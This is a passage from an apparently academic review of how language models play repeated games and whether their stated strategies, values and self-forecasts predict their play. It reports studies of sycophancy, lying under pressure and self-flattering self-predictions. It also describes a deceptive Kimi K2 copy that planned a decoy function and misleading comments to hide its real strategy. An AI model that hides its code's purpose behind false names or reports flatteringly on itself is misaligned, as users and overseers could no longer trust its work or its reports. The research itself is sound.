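| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat (loosely) |

The models hardly differ until a player defects. After that, Claude Sonnet 4 exactly matches Forgiver, which defects only after it cooperated and the other player defected, while GPT-4o exactly matches grim trigger.

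The other labels fit less closely. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection at the same rate regardless of the player's own last move, but Llama cooperated 26 percent of the time after CD (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40) and 56 percent after DD (42 to 69), and these intervals do not overlap. Gemini cooperated 42 percent of the time after mutual defection, which is slightly closer to grim trigger's 0 percent than to win-stay, lose-shift's 100 percent. Even a count of 0 in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent.

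A vector can also be used to calculate how the strategy would do against opponents it has not played. Against Forgiver, a player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in the second, after which Forgiver cooperates again and the cycle repeats. The average is 3 points a round, the same as for steady cooperation, so the defector gains nothing in an endless game. But if the game can stop after any round, the defector earns more on average, because the 5 always comes before the 1. With a one-in-two chance of stopping after each round, always defecting earns an average of 7.3 points per game and steady cooperation earns 6. A model that adjusted its plan to the length of the game would therefore have a reason to drop Forgiver as games get shorter.

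### The effect of one added line

Pal and colleagues added a line to the prompt that gave the probability of stopping after each round as 1, 10, 20 or 50 percent. Claude's counts did not change. Llama switched from a forgiving strategy to grim trigger when the line was added, and kept to it at every probability. Without the line, GPT-5 cooperated after exploiting its partner in 27 of 50 trials. This rose to 43 with a 1 percent chance of stopping, but fell to 9 with a 50 percent chance. Its cooperation after mutual defection also fell, from 50 to 32. Gemini opened with cooperation less often as the stopping probability rose. GPT-4o cooperated more often after mutual defection once the prompt mentioned a probability, but showed no steady trend as the probability increased.

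Theory predicts less cooperation in shorter games, and only GPT-5 and Gemini moved broadly in that direction. Llama stopped forgiving when the line giving a 1 percent chance of stopping was added. This is also odd, because that chance gives an average of 100 rounds, which is compatible with "several rounds" of unknown number.

In other trials, the researchers added a single instruction, "Maximize your own number of points," which adds little to a prompt that already defines the final reward as the total number of points. Even so, Claude went from Forgiver to defecting in all 250 replies. GPT-4o and Gemini defected in every first round, and cooperated after mutual cooperation in only 15 and 12 of 50 trials, respectively. Llama switched to grim trigger. GPT-5 changed least. It still cooperated in every first round and after mutual cooperation, but became less forgiving after mutual defection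 (38 of 50).

Under "Think about fair outcomes", all five models cooperated in every trial in the first round, after mutual cooperation, and after mutual defection. But when a partner had just exploited them, Gemini cooperated in 48 of 50 trials and the other models in no more than 3 each. Under "Be a saint", four models always cooperated, while Llama still defected every time after a partner had exploited it. Even the vague "Play like a pro" reduced the number of trials in which Claude cooperated after exploiting its partner from 50 to 5.

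The payoffs were identical in all these trials, so each vector describes a model together with a particular prompt. If a company asks a model for its plan in neutral wording and then deploys the model with an instruction to get the best deal, the plan may be a poor predictor of how the model will act.

### The ten-round matches

The same study had the models play full games. Each model played once against each of the other four and once against a copy of itself, for a total of 15 matches. The researchers ran this set twice, once telling the models that the interaction would last at least 10 rounds and once that it would last exactly 10. In both runs, the prompt listed every earlier round.

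When the end was unknown, all 300 moves were cooperative. Thirty were opening moves and 270 followed mutual cooperation, so the matches tested only two of the five numbers in each vector, the two on which the models barely differ. GPT-4o could have played by Claude's vector, or Claude by Llama's, and made the same moves.

Gemini's opening move is the only place where a vector and the matches could have differed. Gemini cooperated in 82 percent of first-round trials but opened every match with cooperation. Each set of matches contains six opening moves by Gemini, because it plays both sides against its own copy. At that rate, the chance of six cooperative openings is 0.82^6, or about 30 percent, and the chance of twelve across both sets is about 9 percent. Pal and colleagues also asked the same first-round question in a separate experiment, where Gemini cooperated in 45 of 50 trials. Pooling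 the two sets of trials gives a cooperation rate of 86 percent and a 16 percent chance of twelve cooperative openings. The matches are therefore consistent with Gemini's answers, though twelve moves are too few to confirm them.

When the models knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round of each of its matches. Six of its 60 moves therefore deviated from its vector, which prescribes cooperation after mutual cooperation. But a memory-one vector has no entry for the last round, and nobody had asked GPT-5 what it would do in one. Since no round followed, the matches did not show how any model would have responded to these defections.

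The other models' cooperation in the last round is harder to reconcile with their answers to isolated cases. A known last round poses the same choice as a game played only once. When the researchers described a single game with no further interaction, Claude and GPT-4o defected in all 50 trials and Gemini in 42. Yet all three cooperated in every last round of the ten-round matches. Llama cooperated in both settings. The log of nine cooperative rounds may have made a tenth more likely, or the models may not have taken into account that the game was about to end. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that a model's answer about a single game may not predict its equivalent decision at the end of a longer one.

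### What a one-round summary leaves out

The vectors record how the model behaved in isolated prompts, not how it described its own behavior. The researchers made up every previous round, so the model had not made the move attributed to it. It also answered each question without seeing the other four. By contrast, a human participant in the strategy method usually considers all the cases together and knows that the answers will determine the outcome.

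The models' answers are therefore closer to direct responses to staged events. Brandts and Charness point out that experimental economists do not allow staging events for people, because it means deceiving participants about what another player did. A model that departs from its vector in a full game may be responding to a different prompt, and has not misdescribed itself.

The vector should predict play well if the model sees only the previous round during the game and the rest of the prompt is the same. A longer log can change the meaning of that round. For example, if the model defected while the other player cooperated, it might have been exploiting a cooperative partner or retaliating for an earlier defection, and one round is not enough to tell which.

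When Pal and colleagues showed the models two previous rounds instead of one, Claude's choice after defecting against a cooperator depended on the earlier round. With one round visible, it had always cooperated. With two, it cooperated in all 50 trials if its defection had followed one by the other player, and in none if it had followed mutual cooperation. Llama's response to being exploited also depended on the earlier round. When it saw only the round in which it cooperated and the other player defected, it cooperated in 13 of 50 trials. When it saw two rounds, it cooperated in 38 if the earlier one had been mutual cooperation, and in none if the other player had exploited it in both.

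Such differences can add up over a game. Take an opponent who cooperates twice, defects twice and then cooperates for good. Applying Claude's one-round and two-round answers to this opponent gives the following moves:

| Source of Claude's moves | Rounds 1–10 |
|---|---|
| Answers with one previous round visible | CCCDCCCCCC |
| Answers with two previous rounds visible | CCCDDDDDDD |

Both sets of answers call for retaliation in round 4, so both players defect in that round. When shown only that round, Claude always chose to cooperate next, and cooperation would then continue. When also shown the earlier exploitation, it always chose to defect, and its answers to the situations that follow would have it defect until the end. The two predictions therefore differ in six of the ten rounds for the same model and payoffs. The ten-round matches can't show which prediction is closer to how Claude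 plays with a full log, because no opponent defected before the last round.

This also limits what the study's tournaments can show about the models. Pal and colleagues calculated how the inferred one-round vectors would perform against each other under 15 sets of conditions. Claude's vector, which was Forgiver in all but one set, won in 12 of them. But the winning vector is a fixed rule based only on the previous round, and Claude's answers no longer followed that rule when it could see the previous two rounds.

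## Self-descriptions, professed fairness and forecasts of one's own moves

Pal and colleagues collected only moves, but models can also describe themselves. When a model states that it values fairness, or that it will send six dollars next round, it can be wrong. Economists distinguish stated preferences, the values and choices people report, from revealed preferences, the ones their actual choices imply. The two often differ in people, who may report an ideal but choose differently when following it would mean giving something up or when circumstances make it difficult.

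Since 2025, a good deal of research has compared what language models state with what they choose. Most of it tests single choices, so it provides only indirect evidence about repeated games.

### Professed principles and single choices

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 23 general questions, including five about fairness and four about reciprocity. Each question offers two answers that represent competing principles, and each model answered 11 wordings of it. The researchers then gave the models concrete situations in which the two principles favor different options. They warn against asking both kinds of question in the same chat, because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to stay consistent with it.

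The simplest score is the difference between how often a model favors a principle and how often it follows it. A model that favors a principle in 9 of 11 wordings (82 percent) and follows it in 5 of 10 situations (50 percent) scores 0.32. On fairness, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.20 and Gemini 0.25. On reciprocity, the category closest to tit-for-tat, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.62 and Gemini 0.29. The reciprocity scores come from only 23 situations across four questions, so one changed answer typically moves a question's score by about 0.17.

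In some of these mismatches, the model does not break its stated principle. GPT-4.1 agreed in 10 of 11 wordings that employees should earn according to their contribution. Gu and colleagues then asked why someone who had contributed 5 percent less than others would insist on equal bonuses. When that person was a colleague, the model chose the selfish motive. When the question said "you", it chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure, which they count as a deviation. Both answers explain why someone made a request, so neither conflicts with the view that pay should follow contribution, although together they do suggest a self-serving double standard.

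In another case, GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five but then declined to sacrifice two. The general question did not cover that case, much as a question about strategy may not cover the last round.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered most of the general questions neutrally (84 percent on average), so Gu and colleagues dropped it from the comparison, although it did choose in concrete situations. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that allowing neutral answers can completely change the result of such a study. When models could answer neutrally or abstain while stating their preferences, the preferences they did state agreed much better with their forced choices. When they could also abstain from the choices, the rank correlation fell to about zero or below. A player in a repeated game must move in every round, so a model with no stated preference still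 plays some strategy. If a study forces the model to state a preference, the question itself may create the gap that the study measures.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) also reports substantial mismatches, using 14,800 actions across 12 cultures and 11 social topics. The mismatches varied considerably in size between situations and models. Its situations, like those in *Alignment Revisited*, were not repeated games.

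### Trust and fairness over several rounds

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard play three versions of the trust game: a single round, six rounds, and up to six rounds with a one-in-six chance of ending after each. The sender could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points. The chatbots played first without any instructions about character, then as a selfish player and as an unselfish one. The data are from late 2023 and early 2024, so the systems are now several generations old.

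The instruction mattered more than the choice of chatbot. In the single round, ChatGPT-4 sent 23 percent of its points as a selfish player and 73 percent as an unselfish one. But the instruction to be selfish did not produce a stable rule. As a selfish sender, Claude sent 20 percent in the single round, 66 percent at the start of the six-round game and 18 percent at the start of the game that could end early. A selfish player may have good reason to send more when a partner can repay it later, but that doesn't explain the drop from 66 to 18 percent, since the risk of an early end only shortens the game from six rounds to about four on average.

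The chatbots also reacted little to their partners. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, human senders in a comparable six-round experiment sent about 14 points more in the next round. Without a persona, ChatGPT-4 and Bard hardly changed what they sent, and Claude sent about 2 points less. Only ChatGPT-4 became somewhat more responsive when it had a persona. A chatbot that described itself as reciprocating trust would therefore have been wrong about how much it responded to its partner. However, each request had the chatbot play both sides of five such games, so the results are weak evidence of how it would have reacted to a separate partner.

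More recently, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. The models first completed 15 sets of one-shot choices of the kind economists use to measure preferences, such as dividing money between oneself and another person. They then played three games of one to five rounds with real, though scripted, partners. In one game, contributions benefited both players; in another, they helped to avert a shared loss; and in the third, both players drew on a common resource. The prompt disclosed the rule that the partner followed, so the models did not have to guess what the partner would do.

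Abels and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to its own earnings and how much to its partner's. Leaving aside the terms for inequality and environmental effects, the value of an outcome is

(1 − *a*) × own points + *a* × partner's points,

where *a* is 0 for a player who cares only about itself and 1/2 for one who weighs both players equally. The difference is easy to see in the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. At *a* = 0, defection is better whatever the other player does. At *a* = 1/2, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting against one is worth 2.5, while cooperating with a defector is worth 2.5 and defecting against one is worth 1. A player who weighs both equally would therefore cooperate in every round, even with someone who always defects.

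All three models had an *a* of about 1/2 in the one-shot choices but close to zero in all three games. Strategy alone doesn't explain the difference, because it persisted in the last round, when no future cooperation was at stake. Abels and colleagues used the one-shot choices to predict last-round play, and every model earned more for itself than predicted in every game. The difference was largest for Muse and Qwen in the game where contributions benefited both players.

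This suggests that an even split in a one-shot task may not predict how a model will treat a partner in a game. It does not show a model misdescribing itself, because the one-shot tasks were themselves choices. The selfish play was at least partly systematic, since estimates from one game helped to predict choices in the others.

Explicit instructions carried over into play much better than the one-shot choices did. The average estimate of *a* in the games was 0.05 when models were told to value only their own earnings and 0.93 when they were told to value only their partner's. Instructions to care only about the environment carried over less reliably. The estimated weight on the environment, which should have been 1, averaged 0.99 in the game about averting a loss but only 0.42 in the game with a common resource.

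### Personality questionnaires

The broadest self-descriptions come from personality questionnaires. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave models a standard questionnaire on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation. They compared the answers of 12 instruction-tuned models with the models' behavior in tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (the tendency to give in to a user's opinion). None of the tasks was a bargaining or repeated game.

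Only about 24 percent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent were in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Most of the larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B, at 82 percent, was clearly above chance.

The comparison with people makes the test harder to interpret. A model that calls itself agreeable might reliably resist pressure from users. Its answers would then predict its behavior, but in the "wrong" direction, because the trait names would mean something different for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) addresses this objection with 300 new statements about things that models actually do, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested detail. Twenty-five models answered every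 statement 30 times. Their self-descriptions were consistent but matched their behavior only on verbosity, so the use of human vocabulary does not fully explain the gap.

Han and colleagues also found that telling a model to be agreeable sharply raised its self-reported agreeableness but had little effect on its sycophancy. By contrast, instructions had a strong effect in the games that Abels and colleagues used, perhaps because those instructions were more precise. "Value only your partner's earnings" refers to a quantity that the game defines, whereas a model told to "be agreeable" must work out what agreeableness requires in a moral dilemma. An instruction to be "cooperative but firm" in a repeated game is closer to "be agreeable".

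### Forecasts by role-played senders

Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, collected forecasts about the trust game from Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models played the sender, who usually had 10 dollars, while posing as invented people with a given age, education, political outlook and personality.

In a single-round experiment, a model ranked the levels of an attribute, such as age groups, by how trusting it expected them to be. It then played the game as each of 50 characters, and the researchers compared its ranking with the average amount the characters at each level sent. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. When the question included the rules of the game, the median correlation across nine attributes was 0.40 for Gemma, 0.50 for Llama 70B and 0.40 for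 Llama 8B. Without the rules it was 0.80, 0.49 and 0.80, so describing the game did not improve the forecasts. These medians are coarse, since an attribute with only two levels, such as US citizenship, can score only 1 or −1.

When asked for amounts in dollars, all three models made a different error, overestimating how much a character's openness would affect the amount sent. Their forecasts overstated the share of variation in sending that openness explains by about 55 percentage points. A model can thus rank two kinds of people correctly and still misjudge how large the difference will be when it plays them.

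Mannekote and colleagues then added the model's own stated beliefs to the game prompt. They also tried altered versions of those beliefs, to see whether a researcher could impose a different pattern. The table gives the rank correlation between the beliefs and the amounts sent. The last two rows use the altered beliefs, so a model that fully adopted them would score 1.

| Beliefs in the game prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
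|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | About 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Reminding the models of what they had said brought the two Llama models closer to their statements but moved Gemma further from its own. Mahajan and colleagues likewise found that putting a model's stated preferences into the system prompt did not reliably bring its choices into line with them. The Llama models followed the altered beliefs much less closely than their own, so they were not simply following whatever the prompt told them. A reminder seems to help mainly when it agrees with what the model was already inclined to do, though even then it did not help Gemma.

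The other experiment is closer to a repeated game. A model played one character against a partner who always returned the same amount, 1, 3 or 5 dollars, or everything available if that was less. The model forecast how much it would send in a round, and the program then ran that round. Over *R* rounds, the score is the mean absolute error,

(1/*R*) × Σ |forecast − amount sent|.

If a model forecasts 5 dollars in each of three rounds and sends 5, 4 and 2, its errors are 0, 1 and 3 dollars, and its score is their average, 1.33.

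The forecasting prompt described the partner's fixed rule, so unexpected moves by the partner could not explain a wrong forecast. The error still grew almost steadily as the horizon lengthened from one round to six, except for Llama 8B with the partners who returned 3 and 5 dollars, where it stayed level or fell slightly.

Forecast error can grow over the rounds even if a model predicts its response to a given situation as well late in the game as early on. The prompt for each round states how much money the sender has left, so after one wrong forecast, every later choice may involve a different balance from the one the forecasts implied. During play, the model also wrote out its reasoning before each move, which may have led to moves it did not predict from a short summary of the game.

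These forecasts also concern a character. A model might wrongly forecast how it will play as a trusting retiree and still correctly predict how it plays without an assigned role. All three models date from 2024. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that models that reason at length before answering may be more consistent, but they did not test any.

### The generic-agent control

Even an accurate forecast may involve no self-knowledge. If a model predicts that it will keep cooperating with a cooperative partner, and does, the prediction may be based only on how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) separate self-knowledge from this general knowledge in *Strangers to Themselves* by asking the same question about someone else.

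Their nine behavioral evaluations cover demographic bias, sycophancy, general capability, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, misuse of tools, lying under pressure, and breaking rules or acting against an employer during longer tasks. The twelve model entries are six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each of the frontier models entered twice, with and without reasoning.

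Every evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy test, each condition is an exam subject, and the model's rate is how often it abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The model predicts its rate for each condition, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. This measures whether the model can predict where it is more likely to give in. A model that makes the same prediction for every condition scores zero. Llama 3.3 70B made such a uniform prediction for sycophancy, that it would never give in on any subject.

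The table gives the average correlation for predictions from different sources. The "items" are the exact questions or scenarios the researchers used to measure the model.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, given the same record | 0.28 |
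| The model, given the items | 0.24 |
| The model, given the items but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, given the items and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| The measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

Direct self-report was nearly useless. Seeing the items improved the models' predictions, but it helped just as much when the question was about "capable AI agents in general" (the generic-agent control). If a model had special knowledge of itself, its predictions should have been worse in this control. They were not, and the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error.

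Two other comparisons in the study support the same conclusion. Models' predictions about themselves scored 0.27 against their own behavior and 0.25 against other models' behavior. Claude Sonnet 4, given another model's record, predicted that model better than the model itself did from the same record. After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for other models' behavior, a model's own predictions from the items still added a little information (a partial correlation of 0.12), mainly on the bias and sycophancy tests. On the evaluations that allowed a comparison, larger models predicted their own behavior no better than smaller ones did.

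Asking models about "you" rather than a generic agent did change the level of their answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description of the situation put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. When they could see the items, the difference was 9 points. On the capability test, where a high rate is good, they put their own rate higher, so the pattern looks like self-flattery rather than a general habit of giving low numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main findings.

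Training did not solve the problem either. The researchers fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior, and the models became better at the kind of prediction they had practiced, but the improvement did not transfer broadly to other evaluations or to questions at a different level of detail. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their answers partly described their earlier behavior. A developer who trains a model to report that it plays tit-for-tat would likewise need to measure its play again afterwards.

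None of the nine evaluations is a repeated matrix game, so the figure of 0.04 is not an estimate of how well models describe their strategies in such games. A repeated prisoner's dilemma has few options and explicit payoffs, and a model can plan its play in advance, but it can't plan its rate of sycophancy across exam subjects that way. But a game also unfolds over several moves. In Blandfort and Pawar's longer tasks, the model saw only the starting point, and they note that weak predictions there may partly reflect the difficulty of foreseeing a long interaction.

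The control itself carries over easily, and the case-by-case plans from Pal and colleagues show why it matters. The average cooperation rates of four of their five models in the five situations predict the fifth model's rates with a correlation between 0.72 and 0.86, depending on which model is left out. If GPT-4o's forecast correlated at 0.7 with its own answers, it would therefore be no better than a forecast made without any input from GPT-4o.

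These correlations are high because the models gave very similar answers in three of the five situations. The average is least reliable where the models differ, as they did after mutual defection, when GPT-4o never cooperated and the other four models cooperated in 75 percent of trials on average. A test of self-knowledge in repeated games should therefore concentrate on such cases and ask each model to predict both its own move and that of a typical AI agent. If GPT-4o predicted that it would keep defecting but that a typical agent would return to cooperation, that would be evidence of knowledge about itself.

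### Where stated values do predict behavior

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute. Five unnamed frontier models compared 72 entities in pairs and said which they preferred. Rankings from these answers agreed closely with rankings the models gave directly (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). In separate queries, the models advised a user which of two entities to donate to. Their advice closely followed their stated preferences (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). They also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they liked less.

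The link weakened when the models had a task to perform. The researchers told them that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to an entity they preferred, one showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no clear relationship. In complex multi-step tasks, preferences had no detectable effect on performance.

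The successful test had several advantages over a test of play in a game. The stated preference and the advice concerned the same entities, and both questions asked for a choice between two of them. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which Slama and colleagues note may have given the models permission to follow their own preferences. Giving advice is also itself a kind of statement, and a model that prefers fair outcomes loses no points by recommending one to a user. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gives up 2 points each time it cooperates with a cooperating partner instead of defecting.

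Results can also depend on which behavior is measured. *Value Leakage* (2026) also used a task that ended in a donation, but it counted a model's attempts to send the money instead of scoring the quality of its work. How long models persisted depended on who would receive the donation. Preferences may therefore affect how hard a model tries without affecting how well it answers. A similar measure in a repeated game might be how many rounds a model keeps cooperating with a partner who defects.

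Other studies find that models' preferences are consistent but predict some kinds of behavior better than others. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes to build a ranking for each model. The rankings predicted further choices of the same kind with 94 percent accuracy, but the study reports a gap between them and the models' other behavior. In *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) derived rankings of values from models' answers to tens of thousands of questions. These rankings predicted behavior in some new settings, but not consistently.

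In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform them, rather than relying on the models' statements. The models showed stable preferences, such as avoiding tedious work, and these were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. So models increasingly have consistent preferences that they could describe accurately, even if they do not yet describe them well.

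Accurate prediction and self-knowledge also serve different purposes. If the models in the donation study all preferred much the same entities, each could predict its own advice by describing AI models in general. Such a description would be enough for a user who only wants to know what advice to expect, but it wouldn't help a company choose which of several models should negotiate for it. The models would all describe themselves in roughly the same way, even if they responded very differently to a partner who defected.

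## Written policies: strategies models write and strategies they are told to follow

A written policy should give a move for whatever the other player does, while a forecast or a stated value leaves most moves in a repeated game unspecified. A researcher can also read the policy before play begins. In some experiments, the model writes the policy and a program makes the moves. In others, the researcher writes the policy into the prompt, and the model has to carry it out round by round.

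### Attitudes turned into programs

For *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis's group asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now several generations old, to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in prose for each style of prompt. GPT-4o then turned every strategy into a Python function that takes the history of the game and returns a move, cooperate or defect. The programs played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. Some tournaments added noise, with each move having a 10 percent chance of being flipped.

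The table gives the share of rounds in which GPT-4o's programs cooperated, using the basic prompt and no noise.

| Attitude of the program | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| Cooperative | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| Neutral | 42% | 99% | 99% |

On average, the aggressive programs clearly did what the prompt asked, though the researchers do not guarantee that each one did. The cooperative and neutral programs are almost impossible to tell apart, and Claude's showed the same pattern. Both kinds mostly opened with cooperation and then played something like tit-for-tat. Either the models did not distinguish between the two attitudes in this game, or they lean towards cooperation when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

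Aggressive strategies also became less aggressive under a second prompt style, in which the model criticized its own strategy and rewrote it. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive programs earned 2.09 points a round against its cooperative programs, which earned 1.55. With the second prompt, the scores were 2.57 and 2.53, not far from the 3 points each side earns from steady cooperation. The rewritten strategies were still labeled "aggressive", which would lead a reader to expect much more defection.

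Noise reveals differences among programs labeled cooperative. Without it, two such programs rarely defect, so their responses to defection go untested. With 10 percent noise, two programs that always try to cooperate would average 2.89 points a round, and two tit-for-tat programs would average 2.25, because each accidental defection sets off repeated retaliation. GPT-4o's cooperative programs averaged 2.62 against each other. Claude's averaged 2.07, less than tit-for-tat, so at least some of them must have retaliated more readily or for longer than tit-for-tat does. Claude's programs averaged 2.51 when it first wrote a strategy for a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, and then adapted it to the game.

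### Where prose and code can part

A program carries out its rule exactly, keeps an accurate count of past moves, and can call a random-number generator if the strategy involves chance. But the rule may differ from the strategy the model described, and checking only for crashes won't reveal the difference. Suppose a model writes that it will forgive isolated defections but stop cooperating for good once the opponent defects twice in a row. Its code instead counts all defections and defects once the total reaches two. Against an opponent who defects only in rounds 3 and 5 of a ten-round game, the described strategy cooperates throughout, while the program defects from round 6 to the end.

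Errors of this kind are hard to count in the 2025 experiment. The researchers fixed a buggy program by hand when its intention was clear, and otherwise deleted the strategy and generated another. GPT-4o also turned Claude's prose into code, so any misreading by GPT-4o would have looked like Claude's behavior.

In a follow-up, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed both steps. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each turn their own prose strategies into code for three repeated games with groups of players. They discarded a program only if its syntax was invalid or it crashed on a set of sample histories, which rarely happened. They kept programs with faulty strategic logic because such faults are part of how the model behaves. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly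 describes unit tests that check that a model's code runs. Such tests could also check the strategy, by feeding the program a history with two separate defections and seeing whether it still cooperates.

Willis and colleagues had nearly all the material needed for this check. They ran every program on every possible history of the opponents' moves in a seven-round game with four players. Each player learned only how many of the others had cooperated, so there were four possibilities per round and 5,461 histories in all. They used the results to compare attitudes and models, and found that Gemini's selfish and public-spirited programs differed from each other less than other models' did in all three games. They did not compare the results with the prose descriptions, which would have shown how often a model's code departs from its own description.

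A deterministic program's own moves follow from its opponent's, so fully testing one in a seven-round, two-player prisoner's dilemma takes only 127 histories. A researcher can run the code on all of them without waiting for an opponent to defect. A match of 1,000 rounds has far too many histories to test exhaustively, but a researcher can still test the situations described in the prose.

### Programs that read each other

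Writing a strategy as code also lets a player show it to the other player before the game. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input. If neither player could do better by submitting a different program, the pair is a program equilibrium. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where mutual defection is otherwise the only one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) lists the equilibria for a library of eight programs that can fully read each other. In some, both players always cooperate, in one they both cooperate with probability 11/18, and in others they never both cooperate.

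The simplest cooperative program cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own, so it defects against a program that does the same thing but is written differently. Programs that analyze unfamiliar code are much harder to write. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 open tournament in which the top three programs ignored the opponent's code and played at random. Language models have made analyzing unfamiliar code more practical, because they can read code that nobody wrote for them in advance.

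Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested models on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model read each program's code and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct about 88 percent of the time, and still 84 percent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on programs that involved chance. The test covers only how each program responds to constant cooperation, and always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all respond to it in the same way.

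In the main experiment, copies of Kimi K2 wrote a strategy in prose, turned it into a program, and rewrote it after seeing the opponent's previous code and the results. Each run repeated this ten times, and the programs played ten rounds each time. The researchers told some copies to maximize their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive where it helped. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and ended up as variants of tit-for-tat.

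The deceptive copies describe their strategy one way in private and another in public. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, one of them wrote a plan to predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply. In the plan, it also told the programmer to include a decoy function with a harmless name and to describe the real method in a comment as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The plan described the strategy accurately, but the opponent received only the code, where the names and comments misdescribed it.

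A reader who follows a program's logic should not be misled by false names. Scrambling the names had little effect, which suggests that good models do follow the logic, although a false name may mislead more than a meaningless one. The copies told to deceive did not score much better than their opponents.

### A model's program and its live play

No published study appears to compare a model's live moves in a repeated game with the moves of a program the same model wrote for that game. Without such a comparison, the program is good evidence of the strategy the model recommends but weak evidence of how the model will act when it chooses each move itself.

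The programs models write may well play differently from the models themselves. Willis's group switched from live play to programs partly because earlier research had found that models playing live missed simple patterns, such as an opponent who copied their moves. A program that detects such patterns may therefore play better than the model that wrote it. A finished program also no longer depends on a prompt, whereas live play depends heavily on the wording of each one, as Singh and colleagues point out in their study of models that play round by round against classical strategies.

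The nearest comparison comes from single-player games. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote complete programs for 16 text games, with up to 256 rounds of revision. GPT-5.2 played the same games live with high reasoning. The programs scored higher in three games, lower in five and the same in eight. These results compare two different models, and only by score, which can be the same even when the moves differ. After so many revisions, a program is also no longer the model's first stated strategy.

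A direct test would not be difficult. The model would write its program and then play live against fixed opponents. In each round, the researcher would give the program the history of the live match and compare the move it prescribes with the model's own. Having the program play a separate match would be less useful, since one early difference could change the rest of the match. As with any stated strategy, the researcher would also need to sample many programs per model.

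### Personas in the prompt

When the prompt supplies the policy, the model has to turn it into moves. Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, tested this early on with three versions of GPT-3.5. They gave the models personas such as a "selfless philanthropist" or a "ruthless equities trader", with three descriptions for each attitude. They also randomly varied the labels, the order of the options and other details, which gave 450 simulated participants. Each participant played six-round games against four programmed partners. One always defected, one always cooperated, and two played tit-for-tat, one opening with cooperation and the other with defection.

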